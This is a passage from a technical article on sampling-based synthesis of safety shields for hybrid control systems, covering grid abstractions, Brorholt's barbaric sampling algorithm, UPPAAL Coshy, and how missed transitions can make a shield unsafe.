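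Large cells also create paths that no real canoe can follow. In this coarser game, the canoe can drift from the first cell to the second and then, while paddling, slip into the third. Each step is possible from some position in its cell, but no single canoe can take both in a row. A canoe that has drifted out of the first cell is at most 24 metres from the pond, and if it paddles next, it moves back upstream. Because the game treats all positions in a cell as one, the opponent can in effect move the canoe from 24 to 39 metres between turns. It can make a similar jump in every period, so longer paths can stray further from what the real system could do.

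With 40-metre cells, no cell counts as safe, even though a real canoe in the pond could stay there forever. The second cell contains the weir, and both actions can lead there from the first cell, so the first also counts as unsafe.

A smaller γ doesn't always give a better shield. Cells of 30 metres do better than cells of 20, because they have a boundary at 30 metres and everything upstream of it is then safe in the game. But splitting the existing cells, for instance by halving γ, never loses safe states, since any action that was safe for the whole cell is also safe for each half.

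A finer grid can enlarge the safe region that the game finds. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) compares the safe region from an overapproximated game with the true one, for a system in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one. With 20 × 14 cells, the computed region covers only part of the true one, but with 280 × 60 cells, the two are almost the same. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) built shields for a pole balancing on a cart, using a grid over the pole's angle and angular velocity. A grid of 20 × 20 cells had no safe cells, but one of 30 × 30 was enough for a working shield. The extra cells matter most where control has to be precise, so *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) uses coarse cells almost everywhere and fine ones near obstacles.

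### A safe system with no safe cells

Brorholt and colleagues also describe a system for which the grid fails completely. A point circles the centre of a plane at a constant distance, and a disc-shaped obstacle sits in the middle, so a point that starts outside the disc never touches it. The controller has only a dummy action. In each period of 1.2 time units, the point moves clockwise through 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees.

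The grid runs from −2 to 2 in both directions and has 16 cells with sides of length 1. The four cells around the centre overlap the obstacle, so they are unsafe from the start. Round 1 removes the eight cells that share a side with these four. One of them, for example, contains the point (1, 0), which moves to about (0.36, −0.93), in one of the central cells. Round 2 removes the four corner cells, which leaves no cells. The point (1, 1) moves to about (1.29, −0.57), in a cell removed in round 1, and the other three corner cells contain similar points.

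No square grid is fine enough for this example with a turn of exactly 1.2 radians, although the paper suggests that finer grids could still work because safety matters only at the decision points. That angle isn't a rational fraction of a full turn, so over time the point comes arbitrarily close to every place on its circle. The cells that the computation has removed by the time it stops form a region with straight edges. Unless that region covers everything within 2 units of the centre, some circle around the centre lies partly inside it and partly outside. A point on the outside part will eventually jump into the region, so the cell it jumps from should have been removed too. The computation therefore can't stop until it has removed every cell that comes within 2 units of the centre. A grid over distance and angle avoids the problem because the distance never changes.

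Unlike the canoe, the oscillator has no margin for error. If an adversary could nudge the point towards the centre by a tiny amount in every period, the point would eventually spiral into the obstacle, and a square grid gives the adversary this kind of nudge. A canoe within 25 metres of the pond can stay within that distance even if an adversary pushes it up to a metre downstream in every period.

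Liu proved that if some controller can keep a system safe despite a small disturbance in every step, then a sufficiently fine grid will also yield a safe controller, although perhaps one that tolerates less disturbance. The theorem assumes that the state space is bounded and that small changes in the state cause only proportionally small changes in the next state. The bouncing ball violates the second assumption, because a hit works at 4 metres but does nothing a millimetre lower. For hybrid systems with jumps like this, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any grid is fine enough, so the engineer has to choose a granularity, solve the game and see whether any safe cells remain.

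## Filling in the game's transitions by simulating each cell

Each transition in the canoe game could be calculated with a line of arithmetic. The bouncing ball is harder because it can land during the 0.1-second period from some states in a cell but not from others. The earliest version of the method appears in Brorholt's master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022). Brorholt first tried to derive a formula for the cells the ball can reach, which worked for free flight. But when a landing was possible, the mathematics program Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer. Brorholt then simulated the ball from a set of points in each cell and recorded where it ended up.

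### The algorithm

Brorholt and colleagues published the general version in 2023. For a cell C and an action a, it has three steps:

1. Choose n evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which gives n to the power k points in k dimensions. These are the supporting points.
2. From each point, apply the immediate effect of a (a hit, for example, changes the ball's velocity at once) and simulate the system for one decision period.
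3. Find the cell in which each simulation ends, and record a transition from C to that cell under a.

A program does this for every action in every cell, then solves the game the same way as for the canoe. The solver uses the same transitions in every round, so Brorholt's program computes them once and stores them. This takes more memory but avoids repeating the simulations.

A single simulation shows only one possible outcome of a random event. Brorholt and colleagues therefore either used the worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce, or sampled the random value as another dimension. The group's newer tool draws random outcomes and lets the user repeat each simulation m times.

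In that tool, the first point in each dimension lies on the cell's lower edge, and the spacing is γ/(n − 1). The last point would fall on the upper edge, which belongs to the next cell, so the tool moves it slightly inwards. With n = 2, the points are the corners of the cell.

### The "barbaric" method

Brorholt and colleagues call this kind of sampling the barbaric method, a term they credit to Oded Maler, a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory near Grenoble. In *Simulation-Based and Data-Driven Reasoning for CPS*, a memorial talk for Maler, Deshmukh (2019) says that purists want to prove properties of models. The "barbaric" alternative is to test models extensively, which works on the large nonlinear models that engineers use. Deshmukh quotes Maler recalling a cartoon from a 1990s meeting on hybrid systems, in which a control engineer says "it is trivial" and a theoretical computer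 scientist replies "it is undecidable!"

The earliest work that Deshmukh lists under this heading is *On Systematic Simulation of Open Continuous Systems* by Kapinski, Krogh and colleagues (2003). They looked for a small set of input signals whose simulations would together cover everything a system could do, and they stored a neighbourhood around each point that a simulation reached. In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler applied a similar idea to uncertain starting states. In another memorial talk, *From Sensitive to Formal Barbaric Systems Biology*, Donzé (2019) defines "barbaric reachability" as sampling a set of parameters, which can include starting states, and simulating from each sample.

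However, Donzé and Maler's algorithm also calculates how far apart two runs can drift if they start within a distance ε of each other, and widens each simulated run into a tube of that radius. If the starting points are close enough together, the tubes contain every possible run. The system is then safe if no tube touches a bad state, and unsafe if a simulated run reaches one. Otherwise the algorithm adds more starting points and tries again. If the tubes become narrower than a chosen limit before it has an answer, it returns "uncertain".

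The shield algorithm leaves out the widening and records only the cells that contain the endpoints. Widening would be easy for a ball in free flight. With n = 4 and cells of 1 m by 1 m/s, every state is within 1/6 m and 1/6 m/s of a supporting point. After 0.1 seconds, these distances have grown by at most 10%. Replacing each endpoint with a box that extends that far in each direction would capture every free-flight transition, perhaps along with some false ones.

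Bounces make widening much harder. Two balls can start a period at almost the same height, both falling at 8 m/s, with one landing just before the period ends and the other just after. At the end of the period, one is rising at about 7.6 m/s and the other is falling at 9 m/s, so no narrow tube contains both. Donzé and Maler's error estimate assumes smooth motion, and they treat hybrid systems separately.

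### Sixteen runs from one cell

With n = 4, each cell in the ball's grid has 16 supporting points. The cells in this example measure 1 metre by 1 m/s, much larger than those in a real shield, to keep the numbers readable.

In the cell with heights from 6 to 7 metres and upward velocities from 2 to 3 m/s, the 16 starting points combine heights of 6, 6.33, 6.67 and just under 7 metres with velocities of 2, 2.33, 2.67 and just under 3 m/s. If the player doesn't hit the ball, it loses 0.98 m/s and rises by 0.15 to 0.25 metres. The 16 runs end in four cells. Nine stay between 6 and 7 metres and slow to between 1 and 2 m/s, three slow to the same range but rise above 7 metres, three stay in the original cell, and one rises above 7 metres while still moving at over 2 m/s.

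If the player hits a ball rising at speed v, the ball goes down at a speed of at least 0.9v + 4. At this minimum, a ball hit at 6 metres while rising at 2 m/s starts falling at 5.8 m/s, and 0.1 seconds later it is at 5.37 metres and falling at 6.78 m/s. The 16 runs again end in four cells, with heights between 5 and 7 metres and downward speeds between 6 and 8 m/s. The random part of the hit makes no difference here, because even the hardest hit leads to the same four cells.

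A bounce spreads the runs out more. One cell covers heights from the ground to 1 metre and downward speeds from 7 to 8 m/s. A ball that starts there at 0.33 metres, falling at 8 m/s, lands after 0.041 seconds at 8.40 m/s. If it keeps 0.85 of its speed, it leaves the ground at 7.14 m/s, and at the end of the period it is 0.41 metres up and rising at 6.56 m/s. The table gives the velocity at the end of each of the 16 runs, with negative numbers for falling balls.

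| Starting height | Falling at 8 m/s | At 7.67 m/s | At 7.33 m/s | Just over 7 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 5.82 | 5.54 | 5.25 | 4.97 |
| 0.33 m | 6.56 | 6.30 | 6.05 | 5.81 |
| 0.67 m | 7.26 | 7.03 | 6.81 | 6.60 |
| Just under 1 m | −8.98 | −8.65 | −8.31 | −7.98 |

All the runs end below 1 metre, so their final cells differ only in velocity. Twelve balls have bounced and are moving up at between 4 and 8 m/s, which puts them in four cells. The four in the bottom row are still falling, at between 7 and 9 m/s, and are in two cells. The algorithm therefore records six transitions. It records the same six for hitting the ball, because hitting has no effect below 4 metres.

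Only one run reaches the cell with upward speeds between 4 and 5 m/s. The states that lead there fill a triangle in one corner, about 0.02% of the starting cell, and 16 points chosen at random would almost certainly miss it. The evenly spaced points include the corners, so one of them falls in the triangle. But with n = 2, which samples only the corners, the algorithm would miss the two cells with upward speeds between 6 and 8 m/s, because the runs that reach them start in the middle of the starting cell.

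These runs always keep 0.85 of the ball's speed at a bounce, so they also leave out rebounds faster than 8 m/s, which can occur when a bounce keeps 0.97. Leaving them out is harmless only if a faster rebound is never more dangerous.

### How many simulations it takes

The total number of simulations is

cells × actions × n^k × m

where k is the number of continuous dimensions. For the ball, the group's newer tool used a grid with 1,300 velocity intervals, 550 height intervals and 2 locations (in the air and stopped), a total of 1,430,000 cells. With two actions, n = 3 and m = 1, this requires at most 1,430,000 × 2 × 9, or about 26 million simulations. Half of the cells contain a stopped ball and are unsafe from the start, so a program that skips them needs only 13 million. Building the shield took 218 seconds, which means at least 59,000 simulations a second.

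Adding a dimension greatly increases the computing time because it multiplies both the number of cells and the number of points per cell. Suppose each dimension has 100 intervals, n is 4, there are two actions, and a computer runs 100,000 simulations a second. Each new dimension then multiplies the work by 400. Two dimensions take about 3 seconds, three take 21 minutes, four take 6 days and five take more than 6 years. The five-dimensional grid would also have 10 billion cells to store.

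Donzé and Maler's original problem was much easier than building a shield. They proved one version of a 50-dimensional system safe with a single simulation, because the starting states varied in only two dimensions and the tube around that run stayed clear of the bad states. A shield has to work in every state the controller might be in, so its simulations have to start from points that cover the whole grid.

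In the 2023 timings, extra points added little time for some systems and a lot for others. For the ball, with 3.6 million cells, going from n = 2 to n = 4 quadrupled the number of simulations but raised the total time only from 17 to 19 minutes, so most of the time must have gone on other work. For an oil pump, the case with the most dimensions, the same change on a grid of 1.1 million cells raised the time from 32 minutes to 5 hours and 23 minutes.

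### Why the safety theorem no longer applies

Because the algorithm tries only some of the infinitely many states in each cell, it underapproximates the transitions. The safety theorem requires all of them, so it no longer applies, and the shield may allow an unsafe action.

Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons to expect good results anyway: more points make the underapproximation more accurate, and the game on cells is often insensitive to small errors because it already treats every state in a cell as if it were the worst one. Neither reason guarantees that a particular shield is safe.

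Transitions missing from the sampled game can only make cells look safer, so every cell that is safe in the exact game is also safe in the sampled one. If the system starts in a cell that is unsafe in the sampled game, that cell is therefore also unsafe in the exact game on the same grid. This happened for the cruise control with cells of side 1 and n = 2. More sample points wouldn't have helped, but cells half that size produced a shield.

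Raising n can lose transitions already found. The points for n = 3 include the middle of the cell, but those for n = 4 don't, so a transition possible only near the middle could disappear. Going from n to 2n − 1 (for example, from 3 to 5) keeps all the old points and adds new ones between them. If the outcomes of random events are held fixed, this can only add transitions.

### UPPAAL Coshy

For the 2023 experiments, the researchers built the shields with a separate Julia program and wrote the sampling code for each model by hand. UPPAAL Coshy ("Compact Shields for Hybrid Systems"), which Brorholt and colleagues described in a paper for the 2025 International Conference on Reachability Problems, builds the method into UPPAAL. It can also compress a finished shield into a small decision tree. The July 2025 release was a prototype, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*. The second version, released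 in May 2026, is free only for academic use, according to UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses*.

The user requests a shield with a query that begins `acontrol`, short for approximate control. For the ball, the first half of the query, `strategy shield = acontrol: A[] !Ball.Stop`, specifies a strategy under which the ball is never in the state Stop. The second half, `{ v[-13, 13]:1300, p[0, 11]:550, Ball.location }`, defines a grid that divides velocities from −13 to 13 m/s into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 m into 550, so each cell measures 0.02 m/s by 0.02 m. In later queries, the user can simulate, test or learn "under" the shield, as with a strategy from Tiga.

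In the grid described in UPPAAL's *Syntax of Controller Synthesis*, decimal numbers and clocks need bounds and a number of intervals. Integers need only bounds, and locations need neither, because their values are already discrete. The example is a water tank with 5 locations and 24 intervals for the water level, which gives 120 cells. The level has to stay between 0 and 10, but the grid runs from −1 to 11 so that a tank that slightly overflows ends up in an unsafe cell instead of outside the grid.

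Coshy also uses sampling to decide which cells are safe at the start of the game. According to Brorholt and colleagues, a cell starts as safe only if the safety property holds at all of its sample points. For the ball, this check is exact, because each cell belongs to a single location, so one point shows whether that location is Stop. The check is also reliable for simple limits, such as a minimum and maximum water level, if the sample points include the cell's corners, because everything between the corners is within the limits when the corners are. But a small obstacle in the middle of a cell could fit between the sample points, so the cell would wrongly start as safe.

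Coshy runs each simulation until the controller next has a choice between several actions, so the decision period doesn't have to be fixed. In a variant of the ball model, the player waits a random time between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds before each choice, and the resulting shield differs only slightly from the original.

UPPAAL models can also call external C code. A simulator only has to run this code, whereas a method based on equations would have to analyse it. An engineer could therefore use an existing C function for, say, a motor's efficiency without translating it into equations. But a function that stores data between calls would be a problem, because the result of a simulation would then depend on earlier simulations as well as on the sampled state.

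### Two settings that can make a shield unsafe

The user has to decide which variables to include in the grid and what happens outside it. A mistake in either decision can produce an unsafe shield, and using more sample points won't necessarily correct the mistake.

When a run leaves the grid, Coshy can report an error, count the outside as safe or unsafe, or decide by sampling. Counting the outside as safe assumes that nothing there can lead to failure. This assumption is reasonable for the ball. If it leaves the grid because it is falling faster than 13 m/s, it will rebound at more than 11 m/s even after the worst bounce and rise to over 6 metres, where the player can hit it again.

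The same choice could be fatal for the canoe. Suppose its grid stops at 40 metres, 10 metres before the weir. Drifting from the last cell leads either back to that cell or out of the grid, and both count as safe. Solving the game then removes no cells, so the shield allows drifting everywhere. A canoe at 39 metres may drift to 46.8 metres, which is still an acceptable position, but it will then go over the weir even if the canoeist paddles from that point on.

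In the thesis, Brorholt allowed both actions everywhere outside the ball's grid and chose the bounds by experiment, making them wide enough that every cell near the sides and the top also allowed both actions. This check shows whether the grid covers the whole region in which the shield restricts the player, but only if the area outside is harmless. The 40-metre canoe grid would pass the check at its downstream edge.

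Counting the outside as unsafe avoids this danger, but the shield may then forbid harmless actions. The automatic option can have the same effect. For the ball, Coshy samples states that may never occur, such as a stopped ball 22 metres above the ground. Because that ball is in the state Stop, Coshy counts everything outside the grid as unsafe.

The second setting is which variables to include in the grid. Leaving some out makes the grid smaller, but the simulator still needs a value for every variable, so Coshy sets each omitted variable to its value in the model's initial state. This is harmless for a variable that has the same value at every decision, such as the clock that times the player's next choice, which is always 0 when the player acts. A variable that only adds up costs can also be left out.

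Leaving other variables out of the grid can make the simulations badly wrong. One of Coshy's test models is a water tank with a pump and an outflow that varies in a regular cycle. If a user left the position in that cycle out of the grid, every simulation would start with the same outflow. If that outflow were high, the shield could allow pumping at a level where the tank overflows when the outflow is low. UPPAAL's documentation warns that leaving out state variables may produce an invalid strategy. Test runs of the shield might reveal the mistake, because they use the full model, in which the outflow changes over the cycle.

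### Synthesis times

Brorholt and colleagues timed Coshy on four models, including a boost converter, which is a circuit that raises the voltage of a direct current, and a random walk. In the random walk, a player must cover a distance before time runs out by choosing between fast steps with a high penalty and slow steps with a low one.

| Model | Cells | n | m | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
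| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 3 | 1 | 218 |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 3 | 20 | 1,430 |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 4 | 20 | 82 |
| Water tank | 168 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |

The number of cells is a poor predictor of computation time. The converter has a tenth as many cells as the ball but took almost seven times as long, partly because each of its simulations ran 20 times. The researchers chose m = 20 for the converter and the random walk because the outcomes of actions in these two systems vary widely.

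The random walk needs about 25.6 million simulations according to the formula for the number of simulations, nearly the same as the upper figure for the ball, but it took well under half the time. A likely reason is that each step of the walk only adds random amounts to a position and a time, while the simulator has to follow the ball's flight and check for landings.

### What the simulator has to do

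The method requires a simulator that can start with every relevant variable set to a given value, run until the next decision and return the complete new state. UPPAAL's simulator can do this, but many others can't. A simulator that always starts from the same initial state is enough for statistical model checking, which follows whole runs from the beginning, but not for filling in the transitions of a grid. Recordings of a real machine are usually not enough either, because they cover only the states the machine visited, and few operators would deliberately start a machine close to failure.

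The simulator also has to handle states that never occur in practice, because the grid covers a box of values and some combinations inside it may be impossible for the real system. If the model behaves strangely in those states, the resulting transitions can make the shield forbid harmless actions.

The method doesn't require access to the equations of motion, which can be nonlinear. The user doesn't have to supply derivatives, bounds on how fast nearby runs drift apart, or a formula that is monotone in the starting state. For random events, the simulator only has to be able to draw outcomes. Brorholt and colleagues write that their method applies directly to the cruise control "without human effort", though someone still has to choose the grid and the number of points.

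Numerical accuracy also matters, since an error near the edge of a cell can add a false transition or miss a real one. A simple simulator moves the ball in tiny time steps and detects a landing only at the next step. Brorholt's thesis avoids this error by calculating the exact landing time from the free-fall equation, applying the bounce, and then simulating the remaining time. As a check, Brorholt simulated the ball without randomness using several different decision periods, some as short as 0.001 seconds, and the ball followed the same path each time.

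## Unsafe transitions that sampling misses

The sampling algorithm finds a transition only if at least one of its supporting points is a state that leads to that transition. If all such states lie between the supporting points, the transition is missing from the game. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) lists missing transitions as one of the four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders.

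### Strips between the sample points

In a one-dimensional cell 0.01 wide, the states that lead to an unsafe cell might form a strip 0.001 wide. With n = 4, the sampled points are at 0, about 0.0033, about 0.0067 and just under 0.01, so a strip from 0.001 to 0.002 contains none of them. Raising m, the number of repetitions, can reveal rare random outcomes but not this strip, because every repetition starts from the same four points.

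If the strip is equally likely to be anywhere inside the cell, four evenly spaced points miss it 78% of the time. With n = 12, the points are 0.0009 apart, so no strip of this width fits between them. In two dimensions, n = 12 requires 144 points per cell instead of 16.

A uniformly random point misses the strip with probability 0.9, so N of them all miss it with probability 0.9 to the power N, which is 66% for 4 points and 1% for 44. Drawing more points lowers this probability but never brings it to zero. In a grid with 1,000 such strips, 44 random points per cell would miss about 10 strips, whereas 12 evenly spaced points per cell would miss none. Evenly spaced points have this advantage only if the engineer knows that every dangerous strip is at least 0.001 wide, which is usually unknown.

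As Peper and colleagues point out, a transition that never turns up in the samples may be impossible or merely rare, and the samples can't settle which. They can limit the "missing mass", which is the total probability of all the transitions not yet seen. If N random samples contain c₁ transitions that occur exactly once, then with confidence 1 − δ

missing mass ≤ c₁/N + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/N)

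Their example is a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers, on a grid of 1,000 equal cells. With 10,000 samples and 12 transitions seen once, the missing mass is below 0.1 with 95% confidence. They conclude that the model contains every transition with a probability of at least 10%, which rules out no missing transitions. A random sample falls in any given cell only 0.1% of the time, so no single transition can be that probable. To cover a transition that starts only from a strip filling a tenth of one cell, the bound would have to fall to 0.0001, which takes at least 8.5 billion samples.

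*Symbolic Abstractions From Data* (2021) also derives the number of samples from a desired accuracy and confidence. This is more informative than fixing the number in advance, but the guarantee is still statistical.

### Thresholds inside a cell

Evenly spaced points include the corners of the cell, where the worst outcomes often start. When the canoeist paddles in cell 4, only the last 1⅔ metres of the cell lead to cell 5. This stretch includes the corner just under 40 metres, so even n = 2 finds the transition. The same is true of any system in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one, because the highest and lowest outcomes start at corners.

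This fails when a threshold lies inside the cell, because the threshold cuts the cell in two and no sample points lie on the inner edge of either part. For the bouncing ball, the threshold is 4 metres, the lowest height at which a hit works. Suppose the cells are 0.1 metres tall and one of them runs from 3.96 to 4.06 metres. With n = 4, the sampled heights are 3.96, 3.993, 4.027 and just under 4.06. Suppose the player hits a ball falling at 1 m/s. At the two lower heights, the hit has no effect. At the two upper heights, it sends the ball down at 4 m/s, and the ball drops 0.449 metres by the next decision, to 3.578 and 3.611 metres, both in the cell from 3.56 to 3.66.

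A ball hit at exactly 4 metres drops to 3.551 metres, which is in the cell below. A ball hit at any height from 4 to 4.009 metres also drops into that cell, but this 9-millimetre strip lies between two sample points, so the algorithm doesn't record the transition.

For the ball, this omission is harmless because the two failed hits already lead to states from which no later hit can save the ball, and one recorded unsafe outcome is enough to forbid an action. In a system where the strip was the only source of danger, the shield would allow the action.

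An engineer who knows where a threshold is can often put a cell boundary on it. The ball's grids have cells of 0.02 or 0.01 metres, measured from the ground, so a boundary falls at exactly 4 metres and the lowest height at which a hit succeeds is a sample point. The threshold at a falling speed of 4 m/s matters less because the outcomes on its two sides are almost the same. A hit changes the speed of a ball falling at 3.99 m/s to 4 m/s, while a ball falling at 4.01 m/s keeps its speed.

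The boundary for landing is harder to align with a grid. A ball falling at 8 m/s lands within the 0.1-second period if it starts below 0.849 metres. That limit rises by 0.1 metres for each additional 1 m/s of speed, so the boundary between balls that bounce and balls that don't is a slanted line, which the edges of rectangular cells can't match.

The earlier example with cells 1 metre tall shows how sampling can miss a reachable cell. Four of its runs start at 8 m/s. The ball that starts at 0.67 metres bounces and ends the period rising at 7.26 m/s, while the next one, which starts just under 1 metre, is still falling when the period ends. Between these two heights, balls that start just below 0.849 metres end up rising at as much as 7.63 m/s. If there were a cell boundary at 7.5 m/s, the four runs would miss the cell above it, although balls that start from 0.783 to 0.849 metres go there.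 Here, too, the omission does little harm, because the runs miss only the fastest rebounds.

### Violations between decisions

More sample points don't help if the system breaks a limit and returns to a safe state within a single period. Suppose a tank may hold at most 10 litres and contains 9.8 at a decision point. Over the next one-second period, liquid flows in at 1 litre per second for half a second and then out at the same rate. The level peaks at 10.3 litres and ends at 9.8. Every simulation from this state ends in an acceptable cell, and so would every transition in the exact game, because both include only the states at decision points.

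The same can happen with a small obstacle. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues built a shield for a satellite that circles the centre of a plane and has to avoid several discs. The satellite moves 0.05 radians around the centre per period, so at a distance of 2 from the centre it travels 0.1. It could therefore pass through an obstacle less than 0.1 across without being inside it at any decision point.

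The remedy is to make the violation permanent in the model. The location Stop does this in the Coshy model of the ball, and an Overflow location could do the same in a tank model. However, the simulator can still miss a violation, because it advances the equations in small time steps, whose size the user can set in UPPAAL's *Options Menu*. If the level rises above the limit and falls back within one step, the run may never enter Overflow.

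### How far one missing transition reaches

In the canoe game, one wrong cell also made the cell next to it wrong, but an error can spread much further. One example is a row of 100 cells with a cliff after the last one. The controller has only one action, which either leaves the system in its cell or moves it one cell closer to the cliff. Solving the game exactly removes cell 100 in the first round, cell 99 in the second, and so on until no cells are left.

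Suppose the system falls off the cliff only from a thin strip of cell 100, and no sample point lies in it. The first round removes nothing, so the computation stops and all 100 cells count as safe. The result is wrong even for cell 1, which is 99 moves away from the error and has only correct transitions. Sampling cell 1 more densely would never reveal the problem.

### Experiments on sampling density

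Brorholt and colleagues measured what share of the ball's transitions their algorithm finds, using heights from 0 to 15 metres and velocities from −15 to 15 m/s. For each combination of γ and n, they built the sampled game, drew 100 million random states, moved each one forward by one period under a random action, and counted how often the game contained the resulting transition. With n = 3, the game contained more than 99% of these transitions for every γ up to 1. Adding points raised the accuracy more than shrinking the cells did.

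The missing share in this experiment is the quantity that Peper and colleagues put a bound on, but a large fresh sample gives a much more precise estimate of it. With 100 million states, an estimate near 99% is precise to a few thousandths of a percentage point.

An accuracy of 99% still doesn't measure safety. A 120-second run of the ball contains 1,200 decisions. If each had an independent 1% chance of an unrecorded transition, a run would contain 12 on average, and only about 1 run in 170,000 would contain none. For 99% of runs to contain none, the accuracy would have to be about 99.9992% per decision. Most of the shields the group tested for the ball never failed, so either the accuracy was much higher than 99% in the states the ball visited, or nearly all the missing transitions were harmless. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it counts harmless and fatal omissions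 equally.

Even a much higher accuracy wouldn't be enough. *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2022) gives an example in which each step halves a number between 0 and 1, and also adds a half if the number is already below a small limit, say 0.001. A random starting number is below that limit only 0.1% of the time, so a model without this jump is 99.9% accurate. But ten halvings bring any number below the limit, so every run makes the jump within eleven steps, and every run would end in disaster if the jump led to one.

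The underlying problem is that runs don't visit states uniformly. Coppola and colleagues give another example, a grid in which every run from the starting cell enters a later cell in the part that leads to an unsafe state. Sampling randomly from that later cell makes it seem that some runs survive, although none do.

The tests that Brorholt and colleagues ran on finished shields, using their random agent, give more direct evidence.

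| System | γ | n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 2 | Unsafe run found |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 4, 8, 16 | No failure found |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | No failure found |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 2 | No failure found |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 3, 4 | Start state judged unsafe |
| Boost converter | 0.02, 0.01 | 2, 3, 4 | No failure found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 2 | Start state judged unsafe |
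| Oil pump | 0.1 | 2, 3, 4 | No failure found |

The unsafe run for the ball shows that missing transitions can cause real failures. Sampling probably misses these transitions because bounces spread out the states of a cell. Even if every bounce keeps the same share of the speed, balls that start in one cell with sides of 0.02 and land at about 9 m/s can differ in velocity by about 0.06 m/s at the end of the period, which is three times the width of a cell. With n = 2, only four runs start from each cell, and they can easily skip one of the cells in between.

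Increasing n from 2 to 4 on the coarse grid removed the observed failures, and so did using a finer grid with n = 2. Each change requires four times as many simulations, but n = 4 on the coarse grid took 2 minutes and 14 seconds in total, while n = 2 on the fine grid took almost 17 minutes. If a coarse grid already has enough safe cells, adding points is the faster fix.

### Why more sampling removed the converter's shield

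On the converter's grid with γ = 0.05, n = 2 gave a shield that never failed in testing, but with n = 3 or n = 4, the start state was unsafe.

As with the cruise control, a start state that is unsafe in a sampled game is also unsafe in the exact game on the same grid. The shield for n = 2 therefore exists only because sampling missed transitions that would have ruled it out.

The likely reason the shield built with n = 2 never failed is that the converter can be kept safe from its start state and that this grid is too coarse to show it. On the two finer grids, all three values of n gave a shield. A coarse game contains paths that no real system can follow, and with n = 2 the algorithm happened to miss transitions on which some of those paths depended. Sampling therefore made the game too optimistic, which seems to have cancelled out the pessimism caused by the coarse grid. These errors might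 not cancel in another system, or under a controller that steers into states the random agent seldom reached.

An engineer who tries several values of n and keeps the first that gives a shield may be favoring values that miss transitions. It would be better to increase n from 2 to 3 to 5, since each set of sample points contains the previous one, and to distrust a shield that disappears as n grows. A shield that remains at n = 5 could still lack a transition, but it has passed a test that the converter's shield failed.

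### How much error the game can absorb

Whether the game on cells tolerates small errors, as Brorholt and colleagues argue, depends on which transitions are missing. *On tolerance of discrete systems with respect to transition perturbations* (Meira-Góes, Kang and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to check this. Its method starts with a finite model and a controller that keeps the model safe, and determines which additional transitions the real system could have without becoming unsafe. The method applies here because the transitions that sampling misses are in the real system but not in the model.

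Applied to a shield, their result means that a missing transition can do harm only if it starts in a safe cell, happens under an allowed action and ends outside the safe cells. This supports the robustness argument, because most cells of a fine grid are far from the edge of the safe region, and their missing transitions usually lead to other safe cells. Even near the edge, if an action can lead from a cell to five unsafe cells, the algorithm has to find only one of them to forbid the action.

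But the argument is weakest at the edge of the safe region, where the shield matters most. There, an action may have a single unsafe outcome that occurs only from a small corner or strip of the cell, which sampling can miss. Larger cells don't necessarily help, because the same n points are further apart.

Meira-Góes and colleagues also prove that the most permissive controller tolerates the fewest additional transitions. In their example, a drone must avoid another drone patrolling a building. The model has 20 states and 5 actions, so there are 2,000 conceivable transitions. The most permissive controller can't tolerate 284 of them, compared with 64 for a cautious controller that keeps the drone away from the patrol route. Every allowed action is another opportunity for an unexpected outcome, so the shield this method computes, which is the most permissive one, is also the most exposed to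 sampling errors.

Their work suggests choosing the additional transitions that the controller should tolerate, adding them to the model and computing the most permissive controller for the enlarged model. For a sampled shield, an engineer could add the neighbours of every cell in which a simulation ended. This would catch many missed transitions where motion is smooth, and a bound on how quickly nearby runs drift apart would show how many neighbours are needed. It could still miss an outcome on the far side of a threshold, which may be far from the recorded ones. The added transitions could also leave no safe cells.

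Another approach is to prefer actions that can tolerate unexpected events. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* (2017) compares strategies by how many unmodelled disturbances they can withstand before they lose the game. Those disturbances are rare, but a transition that sampling missed may occur every time the system passes through the same part of a cell.

### Searching for the missing transitions

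Coshy uses the same n in every cell. Since only a few transitions can make the shield unsafe, it would be more efficient to look for those. Falsification is the search for behaviour that violates a requirement, and several falsification methods concentrate their samples where a violation seems likely. *Part-X* (2021) repeatedly divides the search space to enclose the violating points, and estimates the probability that regions with such points exist. *Gimitest* (2026) presents a tool for testing reinforcement-learning agents and describes methods that use machine-learning models and genetic algorithms to steer the search towards faulty runs.

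*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) focuses on boundary states, which have successors that inevitably lead to an unsafe state. Its method searches for a run that passes through such states, then tests the agent at those states and slightly before or after them. According to *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), the method depends on first finding a suitable run and may overlook safety problems in more complex environments.

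These methods test a trained agent, but the idea would suit a shield well, because solving the game already locates the boundary between safe and unsafe cells. A program could solve the game, find the safe cells from which an allowed action ends next to an unsafe cell, and sample only those safe cells more densely. If it found new transitions, it would add them and solve the game again. If 5,000 of the ball's 900,000 cells needed denser sampling, n = 100 would take 50 million simulations per action, compared with 9 billion for the whole grid. The search could still miss a strip narrower than the new spacing, or a sudden jump from a cell that seemed far from the boundary.

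Counterexample-guided refinement wouldn't help here, because it doesn't search for real transitions that the finite model lacks. As Peper and colleagues describe it, the method checks whether a failure in the model can happen in the real system and, if not, splits cells to remove the false transitions that caused it.

Ordinary test runs can help with that search with almost no extra work. A program can compare each step of a run with the recorded transitions and add any that are missing. The comparison also measures accuracy in the states the controller visits, instead of averaging over the whole grid. If a shielded run leaves the safe cells, the step on which it leaves must be a missing transition, because the shield allows an action only when all its recorded outcomes are safe. For the ball with n = 2, the unsafe run would therefore have identified at least one transition to add.

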